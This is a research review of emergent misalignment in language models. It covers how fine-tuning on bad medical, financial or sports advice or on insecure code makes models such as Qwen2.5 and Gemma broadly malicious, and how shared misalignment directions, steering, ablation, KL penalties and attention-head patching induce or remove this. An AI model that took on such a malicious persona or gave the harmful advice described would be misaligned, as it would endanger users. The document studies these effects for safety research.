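The human-written version did not produce coherent misalignment. Its highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, where 32% of answers were incoherent. Unedited pages did even worse, and often made the models write web-page text instead of answering the question. The synthetic version produced 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, with just under 10% incoherent. It also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8% when trained on pairs built from Gemma 3's pages, more than with pairs built from its own.

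Some of the misalignment comes from the synthetic format rather than the pages. Training on synthetic pairs built from random web pages still gave misalignment rates of 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2. A likely reason is that the prompt told GPT-4o-mini not to soften anything or add warnings, and answers without warnings resemble bad advice even when the subject is harmless. At the same learning rate, pairs from the selected pages gave rates of 10.4% and 6.3%, although Gemma 2's incoherence rate was then 16%. Across both models and two learning rates, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned after training on pairs from the selected pages, compared with 45 of 1,920 for the random pages, for a combined odds ratio of 2.32. The group warns that the answers come from single training runs and only eight questions, so the statistics understate the true uncertainty.

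The selected pages had also passed a filter for harmful content, which the random pages apparently had not, so the extra misalignment could come from the filter as much as from the SAE. A fair test would apply the same filter to random pages. If those pages caused as much misalignment, the latents would have added nothing to what a language model can find by reading.

The negative result for human-written text is weaker than it looks. Only two of the twelve training runs on the edited pages stayed under 10% incoherence, and both used 500 pages and the lowest learning rate. At that learning rate, synthetic pairs produced 2.1% misalignment, even with twice as many examples. The setting was too weak to induce much misalignment with any of this data, and in stronger settings the models trained on human text became incoherent before they became misaligned. The experiment shows that web pages are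 bad fine-tuning data for chat models, but it is weaker evidence about whether human writing in a suitable form could cause emergent misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues know of no case of emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on human-written data. This is consistent with the weak and incoherent effects OpenAI saw when it trained GPT-4o on human text. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether emergent misalignment depends on the question-and-answer format or on something about how language models write. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that people wrote to real questions would help show which matters. The choice of examples may also matter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data gave up to 60% misalignment, compared with only 20% for a different 5%.

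### Whether the personas come from pre-training

One interpretation from Vetter's group is that fine-tuning links the assistant's role to a persona the model already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Synthetic data would do this efficiently because it is already in the assistant's format. This would explain why a few thousand examples are enough.

There is good evidence that the representation exists before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this without an SAE by having the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activation defined a small set of persona directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment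 rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random set had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the removal may have prevented the learning of bad advice in general and not just its spread.

There is much less evidence about pre-training itself. Nadaf points out that his model had already been through instruction tuning, which could have created the directions. The same applies to Arditi and Chen's SAEs. A latent that is active on attempts to jailbreak an assistant may well come partly from safety training, where a model sees many such attempts. The web search can't settle this, because the pages that activate a latent now may not be the ones the model learned it from.

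The direct test is to change the pre-training data, which Vetter's group couldn't afford. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by pre-training models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. For one model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet. The data for others included extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Before any further training, the filtered model chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one.

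The filtering didn't protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four versions became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Stories about evil AI are therefore probably not necessary for emergent misalignment. But the villains, abusers and mocking columnists in Vetter's search are mostly human, and the blocklist would have left most of them in. Removing that material would be much harder because it appears throughout fiction, politics and everyday argument. A model trained without it might also be worse at recognising manipulation when a user describes it.

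## One misalignment direction across several bad-advice datasets

The SAE studies found several latents in each model that could make it malicious, but no single latent accounted for all of its misbehaviour. In June 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported a simpler pattern across copies of one model fine-tuned on different bad-advice datasets. They computed a misalignment direction in each copy and found that the directions were very similar. Removing the direction found in one copy from other copies also removed most of their misalignment. They then asked why training on bad medical advice causes such a general change, when a change confined to medicine would seem to fit the data just as well.

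### The bad-advice test models

Turner's group trained its main test models on its medical, financial and extreme-sports datasets. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the medical set contains 7,049 matched pairs of bad and good answers. The group released no good answers for finance or sports, so only the medical set has a ready-made control.

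Most of the test models use a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + sBA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds

s(a · x)b

to the matrix's output for an input x. It computes one number from the input and adds that multiple of one fixed vector. Wang and colleagues recount that Turner's group produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Such a small change makes the cause easier to trace, because everything the adapter does to the rest of the model has to pass through b.

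Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, rebuilt two of these models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky financial advice dataset, and both became misaligned. One had a single rank-1 adapter with a large scaling factor of 256, and the other had rank-32 adapters throughout the network with a scaling factor of 64.

A second finding from Turner's group held up less well. The group had reported that the rank-1 adapter turned sharply during training, which suggested a sudden transition from aligned to misaligned. Rao and colleagues measured such turns with

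cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎)

where v₍t₎ is the adapter's vector at training step t. The value is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. They saw a spike around step 200 when they first trained on bad advice, but none when they went on to train on good advice and then on bad advice again. The good advice re-aligned the model very quickly, so its behaviour can change a lot without a sharp turn in the adapter.

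Emergent misalignment from these datasets doesn't require adapters. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the bad medical advice and got 22.1% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% after good medical advice. However, the smallest adapters may not reproduce every effect of larger ones. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined how a model's preference for harmless tasks biases its prediction of a coin flip in the user's turn. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rank-1 sports and finance models lost about half of the original bias, and the rank-32 models lost far more.

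### How similar the directions are

Soligo's group used the mean difference to find a direction in each model. Wang and colleagues describe the two sets of activations as coming from the same misaligned model, on its aligned and its misaligned answers. A change that fine-tuning made to every answer would then cancel out. (Nadaf describes the contrast differently, as one between the misaligned model and its starting point.)

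In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ran a retest on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training one copy on each of the three datasets. The copies gave 26.8% (medicine), 34.5% (finance) and 27.3% (sports) misaligned answers to prompts outside their training fields. Haseeb and Tahir computed mean differences in activations from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, averaging within each answer first so that long answers didn't dominate.

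Nadaf reports that in the 2025 study, the cosine similarity between directions from different models was above 0.8 in all but four layers. This is far above chance, but the directions still differ. At a cosine of 0.8, two directions are 37 degrees apart, and 36% of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

The result also held in another model family. Li and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, although directions from code-trained models were much less similar.

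Some of this similarity may come from the text rather than the fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir's retest ran all three models on the same 50 pairs, which the medical model had generated. Copies of one model are likely to process the same text in similar ways, so their mean differences could be close even if fine-tuning had changed each copy differently. Running the original model on the same pairs would show how much of the direction existed before fine-tuning.

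Nadaf's retest is less exposed to this problem because it compares the shifts that fine-tuning caused in the activations. Nadaf took the three published 14B models, removed a component common to their shifts, and measured how closely the remaining shifts aligned. Their similarity averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. This is good evidence that training on the three datasets shifts this model's activations in much the same direction.

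The misaligned behaviour also carried over between fields, more strongly from finance to medicine than the reverse. Nadaf measured how much higher a model's log-probability was for misaligned answers than for aligned ones. Training on bad financial advice raised this difference by 51 on medical questions, while training on bad medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial questions.

A high cosine can also overstate how much two directions have in common. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two vectors may look similar mainly because both have large components along those high-variance directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and got a cosine of about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after.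 They conclude that the shared part is real but modest. They compared model versions rather than datasets, but a raw cosine of 0.8 between datasets could shrink in the same way.

All the models in the 2025 study were also low-rank fine-tunes of one checkpoint. Nadaf points out that the study therefore shows several updates converging from a common starting point. It doesn't show that models with different pre-training develop the same direction. Comparing directions across such models by cosine would first require mapping one model's activation space onto the other's.

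### Steering and ablation with the shared direction

Wang and colleagues summarise the 2025 result as showing that adding the direction to the aligned model makes it misaligned. Soligo's group found that this works best in the central layers, roughly layers 20 to 28 of 48. The central layers also matter in models with an adapter at every layer, where removing the first 12 and last 12 adapters reduced misalignment by only about a quarter.

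*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the result to a model without that fine-tuning. This also produced broad misalignment, across several model families and sizes. The steered models' harmful answers were more actionable than those of fine-tuned models, so steering may reproduce the breadth of the misbehaviour but not its character.

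Haseeb and Tahir instead steered models that were already misaligned. At layer 23, misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 for medicine, from 7 to 10 out of 20 for finance, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 for sports. They used this test only to check their choice of layer, and the medicine and finance samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect well.

The ablation results are more informative about what the fine-tuned models depend on. Nadaf reports them from the 2025 study:

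| Intervention | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the layer-24 direction from every layer of a misaligned model | Misalignment falls from 17% to 0.25% |
| Remove it from layer 24 only | Misalignment falls from 17% to 4% |
| Remove it from two models trained on other data with other adapters | Misalignment falls by 90% and 78% |

The transfer to other models is the best evidence for a shared direction. A direction taken from one model's answers could reflect quirks of that model's dataset, but removing those quirks should have little effect on a model trained on different data. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence because two directions can be similar without either affecting behaviour. The remaining 10 and 22% could depend on the part of each model's direction that the others don't share.

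Nadaf's persona directions, found by contrasting reckless and careful speakers in the original model, had a weaker effect in a comparable test. Removing them while an already misaligned model generated its answers cut misalignment by 36%, while removing random directions had no such effect. Nadaf removed them at only three layers, but that probably doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, because Soligo's group cut misalignment by about three quarters at a single layer. A direction taken from a misaligned model's answers may capture something that fine-tuning strengthened and that Nadaf's contrast misses.

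Soligo and colleagues hypothesized that the shared direction already existed in the original model, based on how well it transfers. They also warned that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

### What the adapter writes

In a rank-1 model, the adapter can only add multiples of the vector b, yet the cosine between b and the misalignment direction was only 0.04. Nadaf calculates that this is 2.9 standard deviations above what random vectors would give, so the two resemble each other slightly at most.

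Other results from the 2025 study suggest how the adapter's vector and the misalignment direction are connected. When Soligo's group removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's contribution, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. However, the two vectors' effects on later layers grow more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. The group concluded that the adapter cannot cause misalignment without the misalignment direction downstream. On this account, the adapter writes a different vector, and later layers turn it into activity along the misalignment direction.

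If so, the misalignment direction is an intermediate step between the weight changes made in training and the malicious answers. The answers depend on it, and several different weight changes could lead to it.

The 2025 study also found more specific directions. Wang and colleagues recount that applying the same subtraction to particular kinds of misaligned answers gave a separate vector for each kind. In models with several rank-1 adapters, different adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

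A model can have both a general misalignment direction and several specific ones. Suppose three kinds of misalignment have vectors of equal length, with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair. Their average has a cosine of about 0.82 with each vector. Taking the mean difference over mixed answers would give this average, and removing it would remove a large part of every specific vector. The general direction could therefore be a distinct "be malicious" signal, or just the part that many kinds of bad answer share. Removing the shared part from each specific vector and steering with the remainder would help distinguish these possibilities. If the remainder still produced one kind of misalignment, the model would have more than one way to be malicious.

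### Training a model that is bad only at medicine

It is not obvious why training uses a shared direction, since a model could fit the medical data by learning only to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues forced a model to learn this narrow solution so they could compare it with the general one.

Changing the data alone did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. When the bad medical advice was diluted with good advice from other fields, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data bad. With enough dilution to remove all the general misalignment, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

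They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_med + βD

L_med is the usual cross-entropy loss on the bad medical answers. D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's and the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions in other fields, and β sets its weight. KL divergence is zero when two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. For example, if the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is

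0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The group built the data for the penalty by having GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and bad answers, as a closely parallel example in another field, such as finance. These examples differ from the medical ones mainly in topic, so the model can satisfy both parts of the loss only if its behaviour depends on the topic.

| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
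| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 bad medical answers | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical answers diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical answers with a KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

A score of 0% on the general questions didn't always mean that a solution was narrow. With a weaker penalty, some models scored 0% at first but became broadly misaligned when the group multiplied the trained parameters by a larger factor. They had learned the general change, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. The group therefore compared only solutions that stayed narrow after scaling.

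Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues also found, in *Selective Generalization*, that a KL penalty works well. They tested seven ways to limit unwanted generalization, and a simple KL penalty on aligned examples did better than more sophisticated methods. Adding such examples to the training mix was not enough, and every method traded some capability for alignment. The choice of examples may matter. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* got its best overall results by mixing in general chat data, selected by how much aligned and misaligned models differed in predicting it.

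Soligo's group also reached a narrow solution more crudely, by training for many passes on very few examples (about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one). The resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they are poor examples of what narrow learning would normally look like.

### Efficiency and stability

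The group compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms, a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, all at layer 24. They learned the steering vector by minimising the training loss rather than computing it as a mean difference. It is the easiest of the three to study because its trained parameters are themselves a direction in activation space.

A solution is **efficient** if it reaches a low loss with small parameters. To measure this, the group multiplied the trained parameters θ by a range of factors c and computed the loss on the medical training data each time:

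L_med(cθ), plotted against the size ‖cθ‖

The narrow solution usually needed larger parameters to reach its lowest loss. Even at that size, its loss was higher than that of the general solution in the same form. Without rescaling, the comparison might have been unfair, because the penalty could have left the narrow solution too small to be effective. The general steering vectors also produced more bad advice on medical questions held out from training, so memorising the training set does not fully explain their lower loss.

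A solution is **stable** if small disturbances do little harm. The group added noise to each trained vector or matrix x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here y is random noise perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y has the same length as x, so does x′, so the noise changes only the solution's direction. At every noise level, and in all three forms, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

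The most direct test of stability removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the same medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, which the group did not find surprising because a strong penalty should push a model away from whatever it penalizes.

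One reader of the early results objected that the difference in loss is to be expected, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an additional penalty and there is no reason that should improve its fit to the medical data. This is a fair objection to the efficiency result, which shows that the narrow solutions the group found fit worse, but not that every possible narrow solution would. The return to the general solution once the penalty was removed is harder to dismiss. If the narrow solution had fitted the data as well as possible, removing the penalty should not have caused training to move away from it.

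The general solution also changes the model more, with about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model on both medical and general questions. The penalty explains the difference on general questions, but it doesn't as easily explain the difference on medical ones. Soligo and colleagues suggest that the model already represents misalignment so well that moving in its direction has an unusually large effect on later layers.

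The layer also matters. A single rank-1 adapter trained at layer 29, 30 or 31 without any penalty sometimes learned a narrow solution, though one that rarely gave bad medical advice. Adapters at later layers didn't work. The general solution therefore seems to depend on what is available in the central layers, and not to follow automatically from training on this data.

Soligo and colleagues had less success isolating a "narrow" and a "general" component. They tracked the steering vector during training and found the three directions along which its path varied most. A stronger penalty mainly suppressed movement along the first. But the three together accounted for only 79% of the variation and could not reproduce the misaligned behaviour, so none of them can be identified as the narrow or the general component.

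### Why general misalignment might fit medical data better

Several readers were puzzled that being bad everywhere fits purely medical data with lower loss than being bad only at medicine, since both solutions give the same kind of answer to a medical question. Being bad everywhere is plausibly the simpler solution, but that doesn't obviously explain why it fits the data better.

The group's proposed answer is that a narrow solution needs a gate, some internal test of whether the question is medical. If the gate fails on a medical question, the model predicts good advice, and the loss on the bad answer in the dataset is high. Suppose the general model has a loss of 1.0 per token on every answer. The narrow model has a lower loss of 0.9 when its gate works and 3.0 when it fails, which happens on one question in twenty. Its average loss is then

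0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.005

The narrow model predicts 19 out of 20 answers better than the general model, but its average loss is slightly higher because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Another reader doubted that the gate would ever fail, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A further reply was that the gate can raise the loss without failing outright. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and the model may assign only 95% probability to the bad-advice rule covering dentistry. If it would give the harmful answer almost no probability when the rule does not apply, the answer becomes 95% as probable as it would be without the gate, and the loss on the whole answer rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model that gives bad advice everywhere does not have this added loss.

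This version of the explanation is plausible and easy to test. If it is right, the narrow model should have a higher loss on questions that are less clearly medical. The extra loss should also fall mainly on the first words of each answer, because once an answer has started to give harmful advice, the text so far shows which rule applies. The group planned to measure the loss on individual tokens but had not done so when it proposed the explanation.

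Even if the gate account is right, it can't explain how far the misalignment spreads. A model could avoid the disadvantage of a narrow gate by widening it slightly to treat anything that resembles a request for advice as medical. This would spread bad advice to dentistry, nutrition and perhaps finance, but it wouldn't lead the model to say it would invite Hitler to dinner.

The rest of the explanation has to come from the model's existing representations. If "give harmful answers" is already a single direction that works in every field, training can use it immediately, but would have to build a mechanism to limit harmful answers to medical and closely related questions. One reader suggested that pre-training text makes such a direction useful because a person who does one bad thing in a story often does others. This is close to Wang and colleagues' persona explanation for GPT-4o. Another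 reader pointed to the training data, which GPT-4o wrote under a short system prompt asking for subtly misaligned advice. Learning that instruction may be easier than also learning a condition on when to follow it.

Soligo and colleagues leave open why the model represents misalignment so broadly and efficiently. Drake and Eberstadt accept that broad misalignment can be the lower-loss solution, but argue that the fine-tuning method and the number of parameters it can change also affect whether training finds that solution.

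## Moving directions and attention heads between Qwen2.5 models

Copies of a model that share a misalignment direction may use different attention heads or weights to produce activity along it. Researchers can test this by moving parts from one model to another and checking whether they have the same effect. Drake and Eberstadt moved directions, and Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of individual attention heads. Both pairs worked mainly with Qwen2.5 models. Parts are easy to move between versions of the same size because these versions start from the same pre-trained weights.

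### Transplanting a direction

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using LoRA adapters. They computed a mean-difference direction from each misaligned model, which they call its persona direction, and added it to a model that shared only pre-training with the source. In one case, they added the direction from a misaligned chat model to the base model, which had not been trained on chat or insecure code. If the direction makes the base model give malicious answers, then whatever turns the direction into those answers must have formed during pre-training.

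The transplant worked, though the effect was small. In the largest run, 71 of the base model's 2,000 answers were misaligned (3.55%), compared with 18 after adding a random vector of the same length and 11 with nothing added. With a sentiment direction, only 0.38% of 800 answers were misaligned, so not every meaningful direction has this effect. Transplants of directions from three separate training runs averaged 2.83% misaligned answers, against about 1.1% for random directions. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth training run because it had produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. The average therefore covers only runs in which training had caused some misalignment.

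The transplant's rate of misaligned answers, below 3%, was only slightly below the 3.4% from the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. Both rates are far lower than the 57% that the toxic persona latent produced in GPT-4o. The transplant's misaligned answers came from all eight test questions. Counting only coherent answers raised the rate in the largest run to 4.92%, so damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

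Drake and Eberstadt say they needed two models because the base model represents the direction but can't express it coherently. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because the base model was the recipient in the largest run and gave coherent misaligned answers. In a later test, it again became misaligned when they added the direction, while two chat-trained recipients resisted. The experiment is good evidence that the direction works across versions of the model, but not that a model needs chat training to express it.

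For ablation, the researchers needed a model with more misalignment to remove, so they used a chat model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, training all its weights. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from the most effective band of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it from every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, though that is a weak control for ablation.

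The more informative control was to remove a code-trained model's misalignment direction from the medical model, which did not remove the misalignment. By contrast, Soligo's group found that removing one model's direction eliminated most of the misalignment in models trained on other data. Those other models were also trained on advice datasets, which may have more in common with one another than with code.

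The geometry of the directions complicates this explanation. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from four datasets after whitening. The code and medicine directions had the highest cosine similarity, at 0.27, while pairs among the three advice datasets (medicine, finance and sports) scored only 0.04 to 0.12. The similarity between finance and sports fell from 0.57 before whitening to 0.04 after. Noise can't explain such low values, because directions from separate training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset uses a largely separate direction within a partly shared subspace.

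However, whitening shrinks the directions along which activations vary most, so it may hide a shared component that could still control behaviour. Removing the finance or sports direction from the medical model would show whether low whitened similarity goes with weak transfer, but Drake and Eberstadt removed only the code direction.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt call emergent misalignment "method-conditional" because training on the same insecure code had different effects depending on the method. With rank-32 LoRA adapters, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the base model 1.8%. When they trained all the weights instead, the rates were 0.3% and 0.06%. The difference held across four training runs per condition, and changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data didn't bring the misalignment back.

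Among LoRA adapters, lower ranks caused more misalignment, with rates of 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The shift in activations during training had a cosine similarity with the misalignment direction of 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the direction by about as much, so this movement seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning in this model rather than a response to the bad data.

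The proposed explanation is that training a small adapter can't easily produce a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses the misalignment direction instead, because activity along that direction also makes insecure code more probable. Full fine-tuning is flexible enough to produce the dedicated mechanism, so it wouldn't have to use the misalignment direction.

Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring the slope of the training loss along the direction, much as Wang and colleagues had measured the loss under steering in GPT-4o. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so a small step towards misalignment lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning it was only −0.004, which fits the idea that the shortcut had become unnecessary. But the slope on secure code before training was −0.37, about 70% as steep, even though secure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment.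 A negative slope alone therefore doesn't explain which data makes a model malicious.

Full fine-tuning also doesn't protect against every dataset. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the base and chat versions. The second column is a separate rating of how openly harmful the training answers are, and the last column is the size of the loss slope after training.

| Dataset | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning | Loss slope |
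| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The sports answers are the most openly harmful, but they cause less misalignment than the medical or financial ones. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that misalignment depends on how close the solution to the training task is to general misalignment. On their account, bad medical advice is close enough that even full fine-tuning on it produces misalignment. Insecure code is much further away, so only a small adapter learns general misalignment as a shortcut.

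Their direct measure of this distance separates the datasets only weakly, so they rely on the loss slope, which puts all four in the right order. A random ordering would be right one time in 24. They also measured the slopes in the trained models, so a steep slope could be a result of misalignment rather than an early sign of it. Measuring the slopes before training would be a better test.

The LoRA effect for insecure code also depends on the model. The effect stayed at or below about 2% at every rank in the 7B and 14B versions. Nadaf also found little effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. In GPT-4o, however, fine-tuning on insecure code caused substantial misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt understand the GPT-4o study to have trained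 all the weights, and they suggest that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in that model. This could be true, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure the distance in a closed model.

The same experiments count against the idea that emergent misalignment is just lost safety training. Drake and Eberstadt compared the shift in each fine-tuned chat model's activations with the direction back towards the base model. The cosine similarity was 0.75 to 0.80 for both secure and insecure code under both training methods. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, and only it produced appreciable misalignment. A model can therefore lose much of the activation pattern it gained from chat training without becoming malicious.

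### Steering and ablation during training

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to stop full fine-tuning on bad medical advice from causing misalignment. They subtracted the misalignment direction from the activations of a 7B model while it trained. This made the result worse. Over three training runs, misalignment rose from an average of 24.2% to 49.7%, and it rose by at least 23 percentage points in each. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4%. (Nadaf describes the result as coming from a single run per condition, but the paper reports three.)

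Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when its activations extend 5 units along the direction, and steering subtracts 4 units throughout training. The weights must then produce 9 units. When the steering stops, all 9 remain, and the model is more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering.

Ablation doesn't create this incentive, because it sets the component along the direction to zero however much the weights produce, so producing more doesn't lower the loss. Drake and Eberstadt nevertheless conclude that removing the direction can backfire for openly harmful data, although in this experiment they subtracted it rather than removing it. When Nadaf ablated a set of persona directions during bad-advice training, misalignment fell to zero. That experiment used a 14B model and LoRA adapters, so the kind of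 intervention may not be the only reason for the difference. Running subtraction and ablation on the same model and data would show how much the kind of intervention matters.

Compensation may also explain a null result. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model towards the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and it became no more misaligned than under random steering. They infer that steering a model along the direction isn't enough to make training install the misalignment. But if training compensates for steering, a model already steered towards the direction would learn less of it, so a null result would be expected.

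Two other interventions reduced the misalignment caused by LoRA training on insecure code. One was inoculation, which adds text to the training prompts that presents the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise requested by the user. This cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in the chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. It also reduced the insecure share of the model's coherent code from 27.8% to 9.7% when prompts lacked this framing.

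Drake and Eberstadt also ablated the misalignment direction in the later layers throughout training, then tested the model without the ablation. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction instead. The model still learned most of the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the control. Each condition had only one training run.

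### Scoring attention heads

Transplanting a direction shows that the recipient model can respond to it, but not which parts of a misaligned model produce it. Haseeb and Tahir looked for those parts among the attention heads of their three Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each of the 36 layers in these models has 16 heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream.

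To score a head, Haseeb and Tahir ran the original model and a misaligned model on the same prompt. At every token of the prompt, they replaced the vector that the head writes in the original model with the vector that the same head writes in the misaligned model. This replacement is called **patching**. The rest of the original model then ran as usual, and they measured its activation h at the last token of the prompt in layer 23:

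R = cos(h after patching, v̂) − cos(h before patching, v̂)

Here v̂ is the misaligned model's own misalignment direction at that layer. If patching one head raises the cosine from 0.02 to 0.03, the head's score is 0.01. They averaged the scores over 50 prompts and ranked all 368 heads in the layers before layer 23. They chose layer 23 because the original and misaligned models differed strongly and consistently there. The full difference in cosine was 0.076 for medicine, 0.087 for finance and 0.073 for sports.

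Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 ranked in the top five for all three models. Three randomly drawn top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. Each pair of models shared seven of their top ten heads, and the correlations between full rankings ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

Random draws are too weak a baseline, though, because the models started with identical heads. Some heads may respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning, or write strongly along many directions at layer 23. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a few heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and a few in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contribute most to the directions for various character traits. The three shared heads might similarly affect tone or character in general. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, but they did not rank its heads. If the same three heads ranked highest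 in that model, the overlap would be weak evidence about misalignment.

The three directions also came from the same answer pairs, all written by the medical model, which probably makes the rankings more alike.

Patching all five top heads together into the original model moved it part of the way towards the direction. On ten other prompts, the cosine rose by 0.016 for the medical model, 0.042 for the finance model and 0.038 for the sports model, or about 22%, 48% and 52% of the full difference. Patching random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.005.

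### Replacing heads in the misaligned models

For the behavioural test, Haseeb and Tahir worked in the opposite direction. While each misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of its top five heads, fewer than 1% of its 576, with the original model's output for the same text. They sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. As a control, they replaced ten random sets of heads per model, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set.

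| | Medicine | Finance | Sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned answers, no replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five top heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Top heads minus random heads, percentage points (95% interval) | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

In each model, replacing the top heads left less misalignment than replacing any of the ten random sets. The answers also became slightly more coherent, so the drop doesn't come from garbled text. This result is stronger evidence than a similarity between directions because it shows that the malicious answers depend on the outputs of these few heads. The effect is much less certain in the medical model than in the other two, and most of that model's misalignment remained.

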